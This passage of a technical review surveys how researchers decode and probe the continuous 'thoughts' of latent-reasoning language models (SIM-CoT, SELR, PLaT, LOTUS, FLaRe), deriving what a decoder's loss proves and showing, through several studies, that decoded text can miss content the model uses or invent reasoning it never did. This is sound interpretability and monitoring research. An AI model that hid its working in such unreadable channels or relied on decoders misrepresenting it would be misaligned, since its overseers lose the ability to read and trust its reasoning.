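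In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) use one model both to reason in continuous thoughts and to decode them into text. In their method, SELR, the model first reasons and answers, then receives the thoughts again with an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. In one version it writes a single step from a single thought, and in another it writes the whole solution from all of them. SELR withholds the question during decoding so that the thoughts have to contain the information needed for the explanation. With Llama-3.2-1B, it solves 42.5% of GSM8k problems when training moves from the first version to the second.

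*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, which has a planner that produces the thoughts and a decoder with its own weights. PLaT cuts the written solution into segments of eight tokens, which need not match whole equations, and assigns one thought to each. The answer is part of the text to be reconstructed, so PLaT has no separate answer loss and needs its decoder. The planner does not take the decoder's text as input.

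*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes LOTUS, a method that doesn't need a second language model. LOTUS puts six blocks of placeholder vectors after the question, with 25 vectors per block in the Llama models. It runs the whole model over these vectors repeatedly, feeding each run's hidden states into the next. Each block stands for one written step, and the model's own output layer must predict one token of that step from each vector. In a variant, LOTUS-aux, an auxiliary decoder reads a whole block and writes its step. On Llama-3.2-3B, LOTUS solves 70.0% of GSM8k problems and LOTUS-aux solves 69.9%, close to the 71.5% for written reasoning. On GPT-2, LOTUS solves 44.1% and LOTUS-aux only 35.5%.

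| Method | What produces the step's text | What it reads | Role after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | A second language model | One thought | Optional, for inspection |
| SELR | The reasoning model itself | One thought or all of them | Optional, for inspection |
| PLaT | A second language model | The thought for one segment | Writes the answer |
| LOTUS | The reasoning model's output layer | One vector per token | Optional, for inspection |
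| LOTUS-aux | A second language model | The block for one step | Optional, for inspection |

In all of them, the target is the text of the annotated path, and the loss measures how much probability that text receives.

### What a low loss proves

A decoder that writes the annotated step well must be getting information about it from somewhere, and apart from its own weights, the thought is its only source. The following derivation puts a number on this. Let *S* be the text of the annotated step and *Z* the thought, both varying across the problems in a dataset. Let *H*(*S*) be the entropy of the step text, which is a reader's uncertainty about it before seeing the thought, and let *L* be the decoder's average loss in bits. The loss has two parts:

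*L* = *H*(*S* | *Z*) + *D*.

Here *H*(*S* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader of the thought, and *D* is the average penalty for the decoder's departures from the true probabilities. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so *H*(*S* | *Z*) is at most *L*. The information that the thought carries about the step is *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *Z*), and therefore

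*I*(*S*; *Z*) ≥ *H*(*S*) − *L*.

Suppose a dataset has 1,024 equally likely first steps, so *H*(*S*) is 10 bits. If the decoder's average loss is 1 bit, the thoughts carry at least 9 bits about the first step. If the loss is zero, they carry all 10, which is the maximum score. A vector with another 300 bits of content would get the same score. Pythia-160M could recover at least that much from a vector as wide as GPT-2's.

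The guarantee applies to a reader who does not have the question. A reader who has it can often work out the step, so *H*(*S*) would be close to zero and even a perfect score would reveal little about the thought. This is a good reason to withhold the question from the decoder.

The loss also has to be measured on problems outside the training set, since a decoder could memorise the ones it was trained on. The exact value of *H*(*S*) is also unknown. A decoder trained without any input can estimate it, but that decoder is imperfect too, so its loss tends to be higher than the true entropy. The difference between the two decoders' losses then estimates usable information, and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on Shannon's measure.

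A decoder can get a perfect score even if the model hasn't done the calculation. When the decoder predicts "30", its input already includes "10 × 3 =", so a decoder that can multiply needs nothing more from the thought. The first thought might therefore contain only the two numbers and the operation. These determine the result in Shannon's sense, so the bound is correct, but the decoder may have calculated "30" itself.

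LOTUS's output layer avoids this problem because it predicts each token from a separate vector, without using the tokens before it. The drawback is a higher minimum loss. Fan and colleagues point out that the lowest loss any reader can reach is a conditional entropy, and that conditioning on the earlier tokens can only reduce it.

### What the loss ignores

The bound has no counterpart in the other direction. To see why, divide the thought into two parts, *Z* = (*A*, *B*), and suppose the decoder reads only *A*. Its probability for a step *s* is then some function *f*(*s* | *A*), and its average loss is

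*L* = average of −log₂ *f*(*S* | *A*).

*B* does not appear in this formula, so changing it does not affect the loss as long as *A* and *S* stay the same. *B* could contain zeros, random noise, the sudoku total, the 45 minutes from solving crosswords and sudokus in pairs, or the final answer. At the same value of *L*, the whole thought could contain no information about some other fact *Y*, or as much as *B* has room for. An upper limit on that information therefore can't be calculated from the decoder's loss and has to come from restricting the vector.

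A real decoder receives the whole vector, but training teaches it to ignore *B* if *A* already determines the annotated step. In that case, *B* cannot improve the prediction, and any reaction to it can only add errors. When the decoder ignores *B*, the gradient of its loss with respect to *B* is zero, so this loss neither adds information to *B* nor removes any.

Other parts of the training objective can reward the model for using the space. In SIM-CoT, the second thought depends on the first, so the loss for "5 × 8 = 40" also sends a gradient back to the first thought. If calculating the 40 early makes the second step easier to produce, training rewards the model for storing it in the first thought, even though it will not appear in the first decoded step. The answer loss could similarly reward a second method of reaching 70 if having both methods made the answer more reliable. Neither loss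 requires this extra information, but the decoder's target does not penalize it.

The answer also need not depend on the part of the vector that the decoder reads. Zhao and colleagues give an example from SELR in which Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded steps are correct: 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model's answer is 2. The answer may have come from other content in the thoughts, or the decoder may have computed the 5 itself while generating the text.

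### Two vectors for Carmen's problem

The first thought vector for Carmen's problem might hold only "10 × 3 = 30", or it might hold "5 × 8 = 40" as well. If the training solutions always start with the crosswords, an ideal decoder prints "10 × 3 = 30" with complete confidence and zero loss in both cases. Comparing the texts or the losses therefore wouldn't show which vector held more.

Suppose instead that the order varies, so that 60% of the written solutions to problems like this one start with the crosswords and 40% with the sudokus, and that nothing in the question predicts which. Cross-entropy is lowest when the decoder's probabilities match these frequencies, so an ideal decoder that can write both steps gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its loss is 0.97 bits, the entropy of a 60/40 choice. The table adds a third possible thought, which contains only the question.

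| What the first thought holds | If the 30 always comes first | If the 30 comes first in 60% of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Only "10 × 3 = 30" | Prints the 30 step; loss 0 | Cannot reliably write the 40 step; loss above 0.97 bits |
| Both steps | Prints the 30 step; loss 0 | Prints the steps 60/40; loss 0.97 bits |
| Only the question | Prints the 30 step; loss 0 | Prints the steps 60/40; loss 0.97 bits |

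The last row assumes that the decoder can do the multiplication. In that case, its 60/40 split reflects how people or programs wrote the solutions, not which paths are in the vector, because the model has not started on either step. A vector that holds both steps would produce the same output. The spread of a decoder's predictions therefore can't be used to count the paths in a thought, since it can be narrow when the thought holds several paths and wide when it holds none.

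Although GSM8k-Aug has only one annotated solution per problem, the decoder faces the same uncertainty if similar problems have solutions in different orders and the wording gives no clue to the order. The mixed order also affects what the model learns to store. A thought with only the 30 now scores worse than the other two, so training favours thoughts that contain enough information to write either step, which could be both results or just the numbers from the question.

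Wang and colleagues provide an example of the last row. In one version of PLaT, a single thought stands for 32 tokens of text, longer than the average written solution to these problems, which is about 25 tokens. The first thought comes straight from the hidden state at the end of the question, and the decoder writes most or all of the solution from it. With Llama-3.2-1B, this version still gets 32.8% of GSM8k answers right on the first sample, compared with 36.2% for eight tokens per thought. The first thought could contain a finished solution, but it could equally contain a compressed question that the decoder solves in writing.

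LOTUS's output layer would handle the 60/40 case differently because it predicts each token separately. It would assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 10 and 5 for the first number, to 3 and 8 for the second, and to 30 and 40 for the third. Its loss would be three times 0.97, or 2.9 bits. Sampling each position independently would produce a coherent equation only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The rest would be mixtures such as "10 × 8 = 30", even if the vectors held two correct steps.

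### Whether training pushes other paths out

The step loss could, however, penalise other content indirectly. GPT-2 rescales its vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them, so a large *B* leaves less room for *A*. If this made the annotated step harder to read, enough training might remove the other content.

This effect is real but probably small when only a few items share the vector. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the signal is 28 times the typical interference when the vector holds one item and 20 times when it holds two. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a short step takes up little room in the vector. Raising the number of tokens per thought from 8 to 16 did not lower PLaT's accuracy on the first sample, which went from 36.2% to 37.5%. Giving each eight-token segment two or three vectors raised accuracy by only about one point. When the researchers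 drew 128 samples, however, the longer segments lowered the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 80.6% to 73.8%.

A stronger version of the objection is that the loss favors thoughts that commit to one path. Suppose the first thought is an equal mixture of the two steps, with nothing to show which comes first in the annotation. The decoder's best option is to give each step a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 1 bit, or log₂ *k* bits for *k* steps. If the annotation always starts with the 30, training will tend to reduce this loss, and one way to do so is to drop the 40.

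However, the model only needs to *mark* the 30. It could store the two steps in different parts of the vector, or give the 30 slightly more weight, and the decoder could learn to print only the marked one. The loss would fall to zero even with the 40 still in the vector. In the small graph-search models that Zhu and colleagues trained, the nodes on the correct path already had more weight on average than the other candidates after one thought. A decoder could learn to print only the heaviest node.

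So the pressure to commit applies only to what the decoder can read from the vector. It works against the equal, unmarked mixtures in the theory of graph search and may well make them rarer. A model may delete the alternatives or keep them and mark the right one, depending on whether they help with later steps or the answer and on how easily training finds each solution.

Wei and colleagues credit their method with preserving the diversity of reasoning trajectories, but their measurements don't establish whether it does. The larger distance between thoughts shows that the thoughts for different steps of a problem have become more distinct, not how many paths any one thought contains. Wei and colleagues leave reasoning along several paths to future work.

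### Sampling the decoder more than once

If a decoder gives some probability to other steps, sampling it repeatedly might reveal them. Wang and colleagues did this with PLaT on all 1,319 GSM8k test problems. The planner produces the same thoughts every time, so any variation comes from the decoder. Ten samples from each thought gave 4.65 different pieces of text on average, and a language model judged 4.35 of these to be compatible with the reference solution. At the end of the reasoning, sampling still gave 3.50 different pieces on average, compared with 1.93 for a model that reasons in writing.

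These counts overstate the variety, because any difference in the text counts as a new piece and the segments often cut equations in half. In one example, the most likely answer from a thought was −10, while a sample from the same thought gave the correct answer, 10. That looks more like uncertainty about a sign than two lines of reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that the variety doesn't establish distinct solution strategies, and that the −10 example doesn't establish superposition.

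Samples from an ideal decoder show the range of *annotations* that fit a thought. If every training solution starts with the crosswords, a thousand samples from the vector with both steps will all read "10 × 3 = 30". A real decoder will sometimes print something else, especially at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Such a sample could be a trace of the 40 in the vector or just an error that resembles other training examples, so it is at most a reason to investigate by other means.

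Fan and colleagues compared a trained decoder with more direct ways of reading the vectors. They chose 341 training problems with a second valid solution missing from the training data, and looked for numbers found only in that solution. In LOTUS-aux, they applied the decoder's output layer to the final vectors, skipping the rest of the decoder. On average, 14.5% of these numbers were the top prediction somewhere, and 49.3% were in the top five. When the full decoder wrote out the steps, the figures fell to 5.6% and 39.2%. In ordinary LOTUS, they were 15.3% and 64.0% using the model's own output layer.

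This fits the prediction that training on one path teaches a decoder to ignore other content. But the comparison is inexact, because the direct reading uses the vectors after the last loop, while the decoder reads each block at an earlier loop. Numbers from unrelated problems received lower probabilities than the unseen numbers, but they are a weak control because many of the unseen numbers are simple combinations of numbers in the question, which a model might compute without following the second solution.

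In the one example that Fan and colleagues show in detail, only the unseen solution to a problem about a bus driver's route includes the daily distances of 24 and 18 kilometres. The number 24 has a probability of 0.77 at position 142 of the 150 vectors, and 18 has a probability of 0.14 at position 116. The annotated solution has five short equations, so position 142 is in a block with no step to predict, and position 116 comes after the end of the fifth equation. LOTUS's loss skips such positions, so at least in this case, the other path's numbers appeared where the training text did not constrain the vectors.

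### Training on several annotated paths

A more ambitious remedy would be to give the decoder several solutions for each problem. For Carmen's problem, these could be one that starts with the crosswords, one that starts with the sudokus, and one that starts with 15 minutes for each crossword-and-sudoku pair. The decoder would be trained to write steps that it would otherwise never produce. A low loss would then also guarantee that the thought carries enough information to write any of the annotated first steps.

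There is little evidence on this. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from additional valid solutions. Those methods have no auxiliary decoder, so the experiments measure how well the models reason, not what a decoder would output.

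Even an ideal decoder trained this way couldn't separate how the problem can be solved from how the model is solving it, because its labels come from whoever wrote the solutions and don't depend on which path the model is following. If half the annotations start with the crosswords, a quarter with the sudokus and a quarter with the pairs, the decoder's best output is 50/25/25, both for a thought that holds all three paths and for one that holds only the question. Prompting for each path by name, such as asking for the pairs solution, has the same weakness if the decoder can work out that solution from the numbers in the question.

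Because the step loss also reshapes the thoughts, training on extra solutions could change what they are meant to measure. A model trained to support three written paths may start to store material for all three. Gozeten and colleagues got small models to hold several partial sums by training them to do so. Freezing the reasoning model and training only the decoder keeps the thoughts from changing, but the labels still describe the problem rather than the model's behaviour. For a decoder to learn which paths a model is following, its labels would have to come from that behaviour, such as a wrong intermediate result that later leads to a wrong answer.

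## What decoders have recovered, missed and made up

Training does not require a decoder to report everything in a thought, but the decoder might still report most of what matters. To check this, researchers would need an independent record of what the model computed, which nobody has. They have instead compared the decoded text with a written solution, the model's answer, or a number they changed themselves.

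### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read thoughts with the logit lens and kept the ten most likely tokens for each vector. The table shows a fuller version of their readout for Carmen's problem, which the Coconut-trained GPT-2 answered correctly. The seventh vector is the hidden state that follows the six thoughts.

| Vector | Some of the numbers in the top ten | Matches in the annotated path |
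|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10, 30 | 3 and 10 |
| 2 | 30, 20, 300 | 10 × 3 = **30** |
| 3 | (words such as "whereas" and "plus") | |
| 4 | 5, 8, 20 | 5 and 8 |
| 5 | 40, 44, 4 | 5 × 8 = **40** |
| 6 | 30, 332 | the 30 again |
| 7 | 70, 74, 370 | 30 + 40 = **70** |

To do this for many problems, they wrote a search that works backwards through a known solution. For Carmen, it first checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens where the model writes its answer, then searches back through the vectors for 30 and 40. After finding 40 in the fifth vector, it looks for 5 and 8, which it finds in the fourth. For 30, it finds 3 and 10 in the first. The search counts a solution as found only if every number appears before the result it helps produce. It ignores operators like + and × because the logit lens rarely shows them.

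The search found the complete annotated path in 54% of the problems that this GPT-2 answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when any known valid solution counted, and to 93% when the search could also take starting numbers directly from the question. For CODI on GPT-2 and both methods on Llama-3.2-1B, the search found a solution in 65% to 71% of correctly answered problems when it could use the question's numbers, but in only 8% to 17% when it could not. The thoughts of these three models mostly show results and not the numbers used to compute them.

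As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's thoughts for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the top-ten lists are not broad enough to fit any solution.

Taking numbers from the question makes the search much easier. In one test problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. If the model answers correctly, the search only has to find the 40 in the thoughts. This helps explain why Coconut on GPT-2 scores 99% on two-step problems. On five-step problems it scores 38%, and CODI on GPT-2 falls from 85% to 20%.

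Some decline is inevitable, because a five-step solution has four intermediate results to find instead of one. But if each result had an independent 85% chance of showing up in CODI's thoughts, all four would show up 52% of the time, and the observed rate is only 20%. Individual results therefore seem to become harder to read as solutions get longer.

### Finding a solution without knowing it

A monitor would not have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that proposes a calculation for each vector and tests it by editing the question. They illustrate it with a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B and a problem in which Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals ever awarded is 10 times what the two have together.

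The method takes the likeliest whole number in a vector as the result of a step. In the third vector this is 17. It then lists the ways to get 17 from numbers in the question, earlier results and numbers in nearby vectors. Two candidates are 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. Changing one number at a time separates them:

| Edit to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Number in the vector |
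|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only the subtraction fits all three edits. The method confirms the later steps, 22 + 17 = 39 and then 39 × 10 = 390, in the same way, and works back from the answer to link them into a solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, they found a complete solution in 93% of cases if each step had to pass one of three edits, 84% if two, and 67% if all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, since the wrong candidate in the medal problem also passes one edit. For wrong answers, the rates were up to 62 percentage points lower. Switching Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B lowered the rates by up to 49 points, so the method works much less well on some models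 than on others.

These edits show that the most likely number in a vector depends on the question in the way the proposed step predicts, but not that the model goes on to use that number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the results as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer. Another reason for caution is that Aswal and colleagues found annotated intermediate results more often at the thought positions of their control model, which has no loop, than in CODI's thoughts. They also found that, in every model they tested, the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

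Replacing thoughts is a better test of whether the model uses their decoded content. The analysis that located two intermediate results in CODI's third and fifth thoughts also replaced individual thoughts with average vectors from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth thought didn't change accuracy if those problems had the same intermediate result, but lowered it if they had a different one. Replacing the other thoughts made no difference. So on these three-step problems, built from 20 templates, the model seems to need little from any single thought beyond the readable number. Because each swap replaced only one thought, the results don't rule out other content that several thoughts carry together.

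### Why a step may be missing

When the search doesn't find a step in a correctly answered problem, the model may have solved the problem without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which three people own 40, 36 and 46 crabs. The annotated path adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The thoughts show 36, 46 and 122 but no 76, which suggests that the model added all three numbers at once. In that case, a decoder trained on the annotated path might still print "36 + 40 = 76", a correct sum that the model never computed.

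The step may also be present in a form the reader does not recognise. In a problem about watermelons, the annotated path has 30/100 for 30%, while the thoughts contain 30 but no 100. In another problem, about recycling cans, the result 21 is missing, but one vector's list includes 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that these numbers could be distorted readings of 21, or that the model combined two steps and never needed 21. The logit lens cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

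*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies missing steps using a task with only one sequence of intermediate results. The model reads a list of numbers, starts with the first, and at each step multiplies its running value by the next number and adds 1. It keeps only the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 20, the running value goes from 3 to 13 and then to 261, which leaves 11. Liang and Pan trained a small three-layer CODI model with six thoughts on lists of various lengths and read its thoughts with the logit lens and probes.

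With two steps, as in this example, the intermediate value is readable from all six thoughts. The logit lens gives it an average probability of between 0.36 and 0.71, and the probes give it a probability close to 1. With three steps, both intermediate values are readable. With four or more steps, even 31, only the last one or two are readable. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts did not make the earlier values readable. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and no intermediate value was readable in the longer problems.

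They explain the difference by how much information each step discards. For example, multiplying by 20 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives the same result for ten running values (3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48), so nothing later in the calculation depends on which of the ten it was. With 50 as the divisor and inputs from 1 to 49, about 59% of steps lose information in this way, because the input shares a factor with 50. No step does when the divisor is prime. The model therefore often needs only a rough summary of the early steps when the divisor is 50, but it has to carry everything forward when the divisor is prime.

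Liang and Pan tested this explanation on a second task that replaces the arithmetic with lookup tables. In long problems, the last intermediate value was readable when some tables merged several values into one, but not when every table kept all values distinct.

This suggests one way a decoder could miss information in a vector. Before a multiplication by 20, the model needs only the running value's remainder after division by 5. If the vector contains just that remainder, a logit lens or probe used to identify one of 50 exact values would mostly fail. A probe trained on the five remainders could test for this. If it also failed, that would be stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the model had skipped the step.

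Information can also reach the answer without passing through the thoughts. In the two-step task, the probes could not read the last input from any thought, but they could read it at the answer position, with a probability of about 0.85. To check what the model used, Liang and Pan changed the last input and restored hidden states from the original run. Restoring them at the thoughts never recovered the right answer, while restoring them at the answer position after the second layer always did. The model takes this number directly from the question, so no decoder that reads only the thoughts could show how the model used it.

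The same experiment shows that the model does not necessarily use content that can be read from its thoughts. After a change to the second input, restoring the first thought recovered about 80% of the answers, while restoring any thought from the third on recovered almost none. Yet the intermediate value was readable from all six thoughts, so a decoder could print it correctly from the last one, where it no longer affected the answer.

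### Text that comes from the decoder

Decoders can also make the opposite error and produce reasoning that the model did not do. In the problem about Tom's ship, SELR's decoded steps correctly end in 5 hours but the model answers 2, which Zhao and colleagues give as an example of unfaithful decoding. They also had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning matched the model's answer in a version of SELR that answers questions about images. Across three training variants, the average rating was 0.49 to 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 to 0.27 when it was wrong.

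Zhao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the text reflects real reasoning. However, a decoder that wrote correct reasoning whatever the model was doing would produce the same gap, because its text would match right answers and contradict wrong ones. A faithful decoder would reproduce the mistakes behind the wrong answers, so agreement would be about equally high for right and wrong answers. The low score for wrong answers is a particular problem for monitoring, which is mainly concerned with cases where the model does something it should not. Zhao and colleagues say that "self-explainable" means the thoughts can be decoded and does not guarantee full transparency.

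A decoder is a language model, so it can fill in plausible content by itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this in ordinary language models. They studied methods that insert a target model's hidden states into a verbalizer model, which then answers questions about them. One method, Patchscopes, needs no training when the target and verbalizer are the same model. Another, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the verbalizer to answer such questions.

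Earlier work had tested these methods on facts such as the currency of a country that the target had just read about. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the target's input text but not its hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only baseline each answered 64% of questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%. Good scores on these tests are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target beyond its input text.

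They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's hidden states. Answering from this imperfect reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most question types. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and working out the answer itself.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained targets on facts about invented people. In one version, each person's attributes matched what their name suggested, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, the attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

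The last test reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful reading of the target could not contain those facts, but LIT still gave the "right" attribute in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing may account for the low end of that range but not the high end.

Although these verbalizers answer open questions about a target's knowledge and an auxiliary decoder writes only one arithmetic step, the decoder can draw on the same two sources. SIM-CoT and SELR withhold the question from the decoder, but the thoughts can still contain the question's numbers, as they do in Carmen's problem. A decoder trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions has had plenty of practice turning such numbers into standard steps. A useful control would be to train a decoder of the same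 design on the question alone and count how many annotated steps it still gets right.

### Changing a number and following it

In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) compare the decoded text with the model's answer in a way that depends much less on what the decoder could guess. Their model, FLaRe, starts from random noise and refines a block of eight vectors over several passes, guided by the question, before it answers. It does this instead of feeding its hidden states back one at a time. The decoder sees only the block, not the question. It learned in an earlier stage of training to write out solutions that another network had compressed into such blocks.

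For each test question, Ouali and colleagues made a twin with one number changed. One question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, and the steps give 16 and 19. The researchers ran the model on the twin, saved its thoughts, and substituted them for the model's thoughts on the original question. The correct answer to the original question is still 21, but the substituted thoughts lead to 19, so an answer of 19 shows that the model used the thoughts.

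They then checked the decoded text for the twin's intermediate values, in this example the 16. The other models compared have no decoder, so the check used the most likely token for each thought instead. One of these models, PCCoT, refines all its thoughts in parallel. The table's percentages are out of only those pairs in which the change affects an intermediate value.

| Model | Answer is the twin's | Reading shows the twin's values | Both |
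|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 40.3 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| Coconut | 8.9 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| PCCoT | 34.9 | 32.7 | 13.5 |
| FLaRe, first training stage | 44.1 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, after further training | 44.1 | 81.5 | 41.8 |

CODI's results show that a reading can miss content that affects the answer. In about 60% of the cases where CODI's answer followed the twin, the reading did not show the twin's values. The question still contained the old number, so the information must have come from the thoughts. But taking only the most likely token is a crude way to read the thoughts, and a trained decoder or a longer list of tokens might have found some of the missing content.

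In Coconut, by contrast, the twin's values were readable in 45% of pairs, but the answer followed them in only 9%. A monitor who assumed the model used the readable numbers to reach its answer would usually be wrong.

FLaRe's decoder does much better. When the model gave the twin's answer, the decoded text contained the twin's values more than 90% of the time. But in about 40% of pairs, the text contained such a value and the answer was not the twin's. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of these cases to later mistakes in the twin's reasoning, which led to an answer that fitted neither question. Across all 824 pairs, the answer followed the injected thoughts 37% to 40% of the time. Among pairs where the model could solve both questions unaided, the rate was 91% after the first stage of training and 76% after further training.

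The decoder can also make a thought look better than it is. Ouali and colleagues note that the decoder writes token by token and can turn a slightly faulty block into a well-formed solution. After 20 passes, the final model's decoded text ends in the right answer for 62.6% of test questions, while the model itself answers 59.1% correctly.

After a single pass, the model is instead more accurate than the decoded text, at 56.7% against 36.6%. So for at least a fifth of the questions, the model answered correctly although the decoded text ended in a wrong answer. The model may have used information in the rough block that the decoder could not recover, or worked out more from the question, which the decoder never saw. With no thoughts at all, the model still answers 39.3% correctly.

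### Why recovery does not measure completeness

High recovery of the annotated path is also some evidence about the rest of a thought, since it makes it less likely that these models solve school arithmetic by a wholly unfamiliar method. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that this may result from training on written solutions.

But recovery measures how much of the *solution* appears in the thoughts, whereas completeness would measure how much of the *thoughts'* content appears in the decoded text. Suppose the thoughts for Carmen's problem contain 30, 40 and 70, and the decoder reports all three. Recovery is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the thoughts also contained the 45 minutes from solving crosswords and sudokus in pairs, or any number of other results.

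When numbers from the question were allowed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found a complete valid solution in the thoughts for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. Those solutions lead to the right answer, so something else must have produced the wrong one. In Bailey's problem, GPT-2 answered 140 instead of 60, apparently because it added the $40 instead of subtracting it. The search found 40 in the thoughts and 60 among the likely answers, which counts as full recovery of the correct solution, even though the most likely number in the fifth vector was 140.

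For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four arithmetic models, the logit lens's top ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability in the median problem. This figure measures how much of the model's next-word prediction those tokens cover, not how much of the vector's content they recover. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 100% whatever else the vector holds, so they don't reflect content that does not affect the prediction.

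The twin test has a similar gap because it replaces the whole thought at once. Suppose Carmen solves 7 sudokus instead of 8. The annotated path then gives 35 minutes for the sudokus and 65 in total. The method that uses pairs also gives 65, with 45 minutes for three pairs and 20 for the other four sudokus. If the model used the pairs but the decoder printed the annotated path, the 35 in the text and the answer of 65 would both match the changed problem, and the text would pass the test as faithful.

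## Searching for content the decoder was never taught to report

If a model solves Carmen's problem by pairing crosswords with sudokus, its thoughts might encode the total time for three pairs, 45 minutes. A decoder trained on the annotated path was not trained to print that number, but a researcher can train a probe to test for it.

### Building a probe for a second path

The choice of label matters most. Across random problems of this kind, the pairs total tends to rise with the crossword total, so a probe could predict it fairly well from the crossword total alone. To prevent this, the researcher can write problems whose annotated steps give the same results but whose pairs totals differ. If Carmen had 5 crosswords at 6 minutes each and the same 8 sudokus, the annotated path would still give 30, 40 and 70, but the pairs would take 5 × 11 = 55 minutes and the other 3 sudokus another 15.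 A probe that can tell 45 from 55 in such problems is using more than the 30, the 40 and the 70.

Graph problems contain unintended cues too. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, built an extended version of ProsQA and found that the correct target tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. A probe trained to find nodes on the right path might learn to count links instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes an extreme case from ordinary language models. Its probes seemed to separate kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but fell to chance once the analysis removed the effects of source dataset, number of answer options and response length.

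The test questions should use combinations of numbers that were not in the probe's training data. If only the wording is new, the probe could have memorised that 10, 5 and 3 go with 45.

A control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Here, the researcher would assign an arbitrary answer to each combination that determines the pairs total, say 112 for 10, 5 and 3, and train an identical probe to predict it. The thought should not contain 112, so a probe that gets it right must have learned a lookup table from copies of the question's numbers. The same combinations must appear in training and testing, with only the number of sudokus changed. Success on the real label is evidence that the thought contains the pairs total only if the probe does clearly better on it than on the arbitrary one.

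Even on new combinations, the probe might calculate 3 × 15 itself, so the researcher trains another probe on only the question and the decoded text. The surplus, in usable information, is how much adding the thought improves that probe's predictions. Ouali and colleagues made a similar comparison for the final answer and found that a reader given only the question was less accurate than one also given the thought.

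A question-only probe that can multiply will predict the 45 perfectly, so the model's mistakes are again the best test. Suppose the model miscalculates 3 × 15 as 35, adds 25 for the other sudokus and answers 60. Nothing in the question implies a 35, so finding it in the thoughts just before an answer of 60 would be strong evidence of the second path.

### Testing whether the model uses it

A model may not use the content that can be read from its thoughts, so the next step is to change that content and see whether the answer changes. According to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), perturbing Coconut's thoughts has little effect on its reasoning.

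Cheng and Zhang's experiment is a good model for such a search. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on graph problems, without showing them any reasoning steps. For each problem they made a twin by swapping the destinations of two links, one on the correct route and one on a wrong route. The swap made the other target correct without changing the names, the order of the statements or the number of links at each node. They then replaced one thought with the twin's, let the model compute the remaining thoughts, and checked whether the answer switched.

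One of their models had to answer from its six thoughts alone, without seeing the question. For eight-link routes with a swap at depth four, the replacement raised the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points. Swaps near the start of the route took effect from early thoughts, and deeper ones only from later thoughts, as expected if the model searches outward step by step. The pattern was less clear in a model that could still see the question when it answered. Since Coconut and CODI models can also see the question, a weak effect in them would be hard to interpret.

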